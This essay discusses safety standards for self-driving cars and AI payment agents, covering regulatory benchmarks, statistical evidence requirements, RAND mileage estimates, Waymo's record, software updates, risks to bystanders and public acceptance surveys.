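Britain has set a higher standard for cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and will make the roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, describes two alternatives that the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had considered. Self-driving vehicles would have had to be either safer than the average driver or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash.

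The government has proposed keeping the standard at that of a careful driver rather than raising it. It argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, that it matches a draft United Nations regulation, and that nobody has defined a stricter one that developers could measure. The final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

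Nobody knows how often careful drivers crash, so the government would judge how a car behaves, including how well it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test, in which the car must drive as well as someone qualified to start training as a driving examiner.

Testers can check how a car behaves before it goes on sale, whereas crash rates take years to establish. Judging cars by their behaviour also reveals faults that don't show up in a low average crash rate. Waymo's cars failed this standard when they drove past stopped school buses, regardless of how few people they injured elsewhere. But testers can only check the situations they think of, so a car might pass every test and still mishandle a flood.

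The same approach could work for payments, if testers planted absurd bills and checked that the agent queried them as a careful bookkeeper would.

### A fixed maximum failure rate

Aviation has a safety limit that doesn't depend on how well people perform. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fixed limit suits failures that nobody can undo, because a good record elsewhere can't make up for them. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

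A fixed safety limit can be much stricter than the public interest requires. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If traffic averaged 25 miles an hour, that was about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving. A limit of one death per billion hours would therefore exclude a self-driving car 100 times safer than human drivers, and people would continue to die in ordinary cars.

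Testing alone can't confirm such a low rate either. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) notes that the limited flying an aircraft does before certification adds almost nothing to confidence that its failure rate is this low. Aircraft makers rely heavily on backup systems and on analysing how each part could fail. That analysis is much harder for a language model, because engineers can't yet predict its behaviour from its design.

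A bank could set a different limit for each kind of payment failure. It might tolerate one duplicate in every 1,000 payments, since the customer can usually recover the money, but only one transfer to a fraudster in every 10 million payments.

### Benefits above expected losses

A customer could instead ask whether an agent does more good than harm on average. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent takes 480 actions a year, or 40 a month, and saves its owner time worth $600. Each error costs $50 on average, in fees and in time spent putting things right. The agent breaks even when its errors cost as much as it saves:

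480 × error rate × $50 = $600

Error rate = $600 ÷ $24,000 = 2.5%

The household could therefore put up with 12 errors a year. The best models fail far more often than that in tests of bank work, but those tasks are much harder, and many of the failures would cost a household nothing. The break-even error rate also depends heavily on the cost of an error, and would fall from 12.5% at $10 per error to about 0.6% at $200.

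Now suppose that each action also carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $20,000, for example because a fraudster takes over the agent. On average, this costs 480 × 0.00001 × $20,000 = $96 a year, which leaves less of the $600 to cover ordinary errors. A $500 cap on losses almost removes the effect:

| | No rare loss | Rare loss of $20,000 | Rare loss capped at $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of time saved per year | $600 | $600 | $600 |
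| Average yearly cost of the rare loss | $0 | $96 | $2.40 |
| Left to cover ordinary errors | $600 | $504 | $597.60 |
| Break-even error rate | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.49% |

Averages make the $20,000 risk look minor because they spread the loss across all households. The average loss is $96 a year, which moves the break-even rate by less than half a percentage point. In a typical year, though, about one household in 200 loses $20,000 and the rest lose nothing. Over 20 years, a household has about a 9% chance of at least one such loss.

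A household with $200,000 in savings could reasonably accept that risk in return for the time saved. The same risk would be unreasonable for a household with only $20,000, because one loss might mean missed rent, expensive borrowing or eviction, and the household may never have enough good years afterwards to make up for it. The $600 benefit would not help much either, because it is the value of time saved in earlier years, which can't be used to pay rent.

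People buy home insurance for the same reason, even though the average customer pays more in premiums than they get back. Few households can buy insurance against an agent's mistakes, but a cap also limits how much they can lose, and it is usually free. A household that can't absorb the loss should therefore set a cap before considering whether the agent is worth using on average.

The other weakness of this standard is that it adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. An agent's owner might save time worth $600 while a spouse with a joint account bears half the risk. The passenger in a self-driving car gets most of the convenience, but pedestrians share the danger.

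### How much evidence a standard needs

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure, and that chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Testers can use this formula to work out how many failure-free trials they need to show that a system meets a standard.

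The 2.5% standard is easy to check. An agent that completes 120 actions without an error, which takes three months at 40 a month, probably has an error rate below 3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%. But showing that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 actions takes about 300,000 actions without one, or 625 years for one household at that rate. A year of correctly paid bills therefore gives a customer good evidence about ordinary errors but almost none about the risk of a disaster, which matters most.

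A company with a million such customers would record 300,000 actions in less than six hours, so only banks and the companies that make agents can realistically test for rare disasters. They would have to count failures honestly and wait long enough to hear about them, because a customer may not notice a wrong payment until the next statement. One failure would raise the number of trials required from 300,000 to about 474,000.

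The formula also assumes that future trials resemble past ones and that failures are independent. Fraud breaks both assumptions, because attackers keep inventing new messages, and a message that fools one copy of an agent may fool every copy. A clean record is therefore good evidence that an agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence that it can resist a determined attacker.

### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

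In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They took the American death and injury rates for 2013 as the human benchmark and calculated how far a company's cars would have to drive:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
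| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first distance again comes from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The third distance, 11 billion miles, gives a company whose cars really are 20% safer an 80% chance of showing it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone, and would also need simulations, other tests and small pilot schemes.

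Ten years later, that conclusion no longer holds for injuries. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, well over the 161 million in the table. Its advantage over human drivers is also much larger than 20%, so it takes fewer miles to detect.

For deaths, the conclusion still mostly holds. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and people have died in crashes involving its cars, even if other drivers caused them. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. With three, the maximum consistent with Waymo's own count of serious crashes, it rises to about 711 million. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need just over two more years without another death to reach that distance.

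These distances also depend on the benchmark. Fatal crashes are about twice as common per mile in the cities where Waymo drives as they are nationally, which would cut the distances roughly in half. The human rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. A driverless car that beats today's drivers might therefore not beat those of 2040.

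One engineer in the mailing list discussion called the estimate that it would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that this misses the purpose of the calculation. Kalra and Paddock were asking how a company could justify putting that many cars on the road in the first place, since the public would then be taking part in the test.

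Strigini and colleagues also argue that mileage should be combined with other evidence. No company would release a car without first testing its brakes, sensors and software. A regulator with good reason to trust a car beforehand needs fewer miles without incident than one that knows nothing about it. The disadvantage is that the final judgement depends heavily on how much the regulator trusted the car at the start, which is where a company has most room to be optimistic.

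### Why an update partly resets the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI companies change their systems constantly. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change as a repair. A repair normally makes a machine more reliable, but it can introduce a new fault. Waymo's September 2025 software release, for example, was meant as an improvement but led the company's cars to pass school buses.

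On the strictest view, the count of miles driven would restart at zero after each update. If Waymo made a major change every three months and drove 50 million miles between changes, a record of no deaths for one version would show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the human rate of 2013, so no version would be driven far enough to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

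The strict view discards too much evidence. An update to how a car recognises school buses probably leaves its braking unchanged, so the earlier evidence on braking still counts. A crash rate that has stayed low through 20 updates is also some evidence that the company tests its updates well. The old evidence counts for much less when a company replaces the whole language model behind an agent, because any behaviour could change.

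A company can gather new evidence of reliability by releasing an update to some customers first. With 10,000 customers taking 40 actions a month each, the new version would complete 300,000 actions in about three weeks. If it did so without a serious failure, the company could release it to everyone else. A household can't run this test, but it can lower the AI's spending cap for a month after a major update.

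### The argument for not waiting

Waiting for proof also has a cost, because people go on dying in ordinary cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a study by Kalra and David Groves that tried to measure this cost. They modelled American road deaths over several decades in 500 scenarios, varying how quickly driverless cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. Two of the scenarios were:

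- Driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and are about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
- Regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

Early release saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. The early cars prevent some deaths themselves, and the experience gained on the road makes later versions safer.

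The study recommends releasing cars once they are 10% safer than people, but nobody could tell when they had reached that point. By the formula in Kalra's earlier study, from 2016, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A company that believed its cars were 10% safer could easily be selling cars that were 10% more dangerous. Kalra acknowledged in the RAND article that researchers still needed a way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

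The benefit also depends on the cars improving quickly after release and on the public continuing to allow them on the road. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than a delay. Kalra thought the right time to release the cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Cruise's history supports the warning, since California suspended its driverless permits after one crash and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, but said neither he nor the company influenced the study.

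The argument for early release is much weaker for agents that handle money. People die when safer cars are delayed, but a household without an agent can keep paying its own bills. Agents can also learn without putting money at risk, by drafting payments for the customer to approve or correct. Driverless cars can learn in a similar way with safety drivers on board, but paying thousands of drivers is expensive.

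### Bystanders and new victims

Passengers accept a driverless car's risks in return for the ride, but pedestrians have no choice. RAND's model adds everyone's deaths together, which can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose 100 people die in ordinary traffic, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. A new system cuts deaths in cars to 64 but raises pedestrian deaths to 26. Total deaths fall by 10%, which meets the standard for early release, but pedestrian deaths rise by 30%.

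A fairer rule would require that no major group ends up worse off. Waymo does well by this rule, since its reported injury crashes are down by more than 80% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A car that was only 10% safer overall could easily be more dangerous for one of these groups.

Even when a technology makes every group safer, it may kill some people who would otherwise have lived. If driverless cars prevented 10,000 of the roughly 39,000 American road deaths each year but caused 6,000 new ones, 4,000 fewer people would die. The new deaths would include some that no human driver would have caused, such as that of a passenger killed because the software mistook a flood for a puddle. The victims' families could truthfully say that the technology had killed them, but the 10,000 people it saved would not know that they had been saved.

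Other safety devices have also killed some people while saving more. Airbags killed more than 290 Americans, many of them children, in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, but saved many thousands of others. Regulators kept airbags and required better designs. If a technology lowers everyone's chance of dying, the deaths it causes are therefore a strong reason to investigate each one and fix its cause, but a weak reason to ban the technology.

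People outside the car seem divided. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* describes a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did, perhaps because human drivers endanger them most. In TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a national survey, about one in four Americans said they would feel more willing to step into the road in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. But three in four thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

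### How much error the public will accept

The public consistently holds machines to a higher standard than it holds people. A 2018 study in the journal *Risk Analysis* found that people would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human drivers, according to Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018). *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews later research that attributes such demands partly to moral outrage, which is stronger when a machine causes harm than when a person does.

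British surveys show how much a modest gain in safety can change minds. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the research company DG Cities. It asked whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety compared with a careful and competent driver:

| Safety of the vehicle | Would use it |
| --- | --- |
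| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

In a second survey in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. But people may be comparing the vehicles with roads they imagine to be safer than they are. The average guess for the number of people killed or seriously injured on Britain's roads in 2023 was 11,402, while the true figure was 29,711.

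More information can make people more willing to accept a realistic standard. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people discussed whether automated vehicles should be held to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. The share of those surveyed who thought this a reasonable test of safety rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The participants were not a representative sample, and organisers had told them that the standard was well above average. Most thought the average driver was too low a bar, and some rural drivers expected the cars to "make no mistakes". When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world crash data.

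Familiarity may affect people's comfort with AI systems as much as reliability statistics do. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports that in February 2026, 71% of American adults were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% were very or extremely comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must exist because nervous people avoid the cars.

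Demanding more of machines than of people is partly reasonable, because estimates of a car's safety can be wrong and a large margin protects the public if they are. Under the harshest assumptions, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 57%, which is still a clear benefit, but a claimed advantage of 10% could disappear. A large advantage is also much easier to prove. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would probably need to drive about 580 million miles to show that it was safer than people, compared with 51 billion for a car that was only 10% safer. But requiring such a large margin would keep a car twice as safe as people off the road, and people it could have saved would die in crashes caused by human drivers.

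Some people say they would tolerate almost no mistakes from an AI that handles their money. In a 2026 YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults for ACI Worldwide, a payments company, 60% said they would stop using an AI agent after one mistake. Only 19% trusted AI assistants to follow their rules for everyday purchases, while 55% trusted a human expert or adviser. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reported in April 2026 that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable letting an agent pay by itself, even within spending limits they had set.

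If customers really did leave after one mistake, agents would have to be far more reliable than the break-even calculation requires. An agent that takes 40 actions a month with a 2.5% error rate makes about one mistake a month. To have even a 50% chance of getting through a year without one, it would need an error rate below about 0.14%, or one in 700. People may be more forgiving in practice than in a survey, especially if the mistake is small and they get a quick refund.
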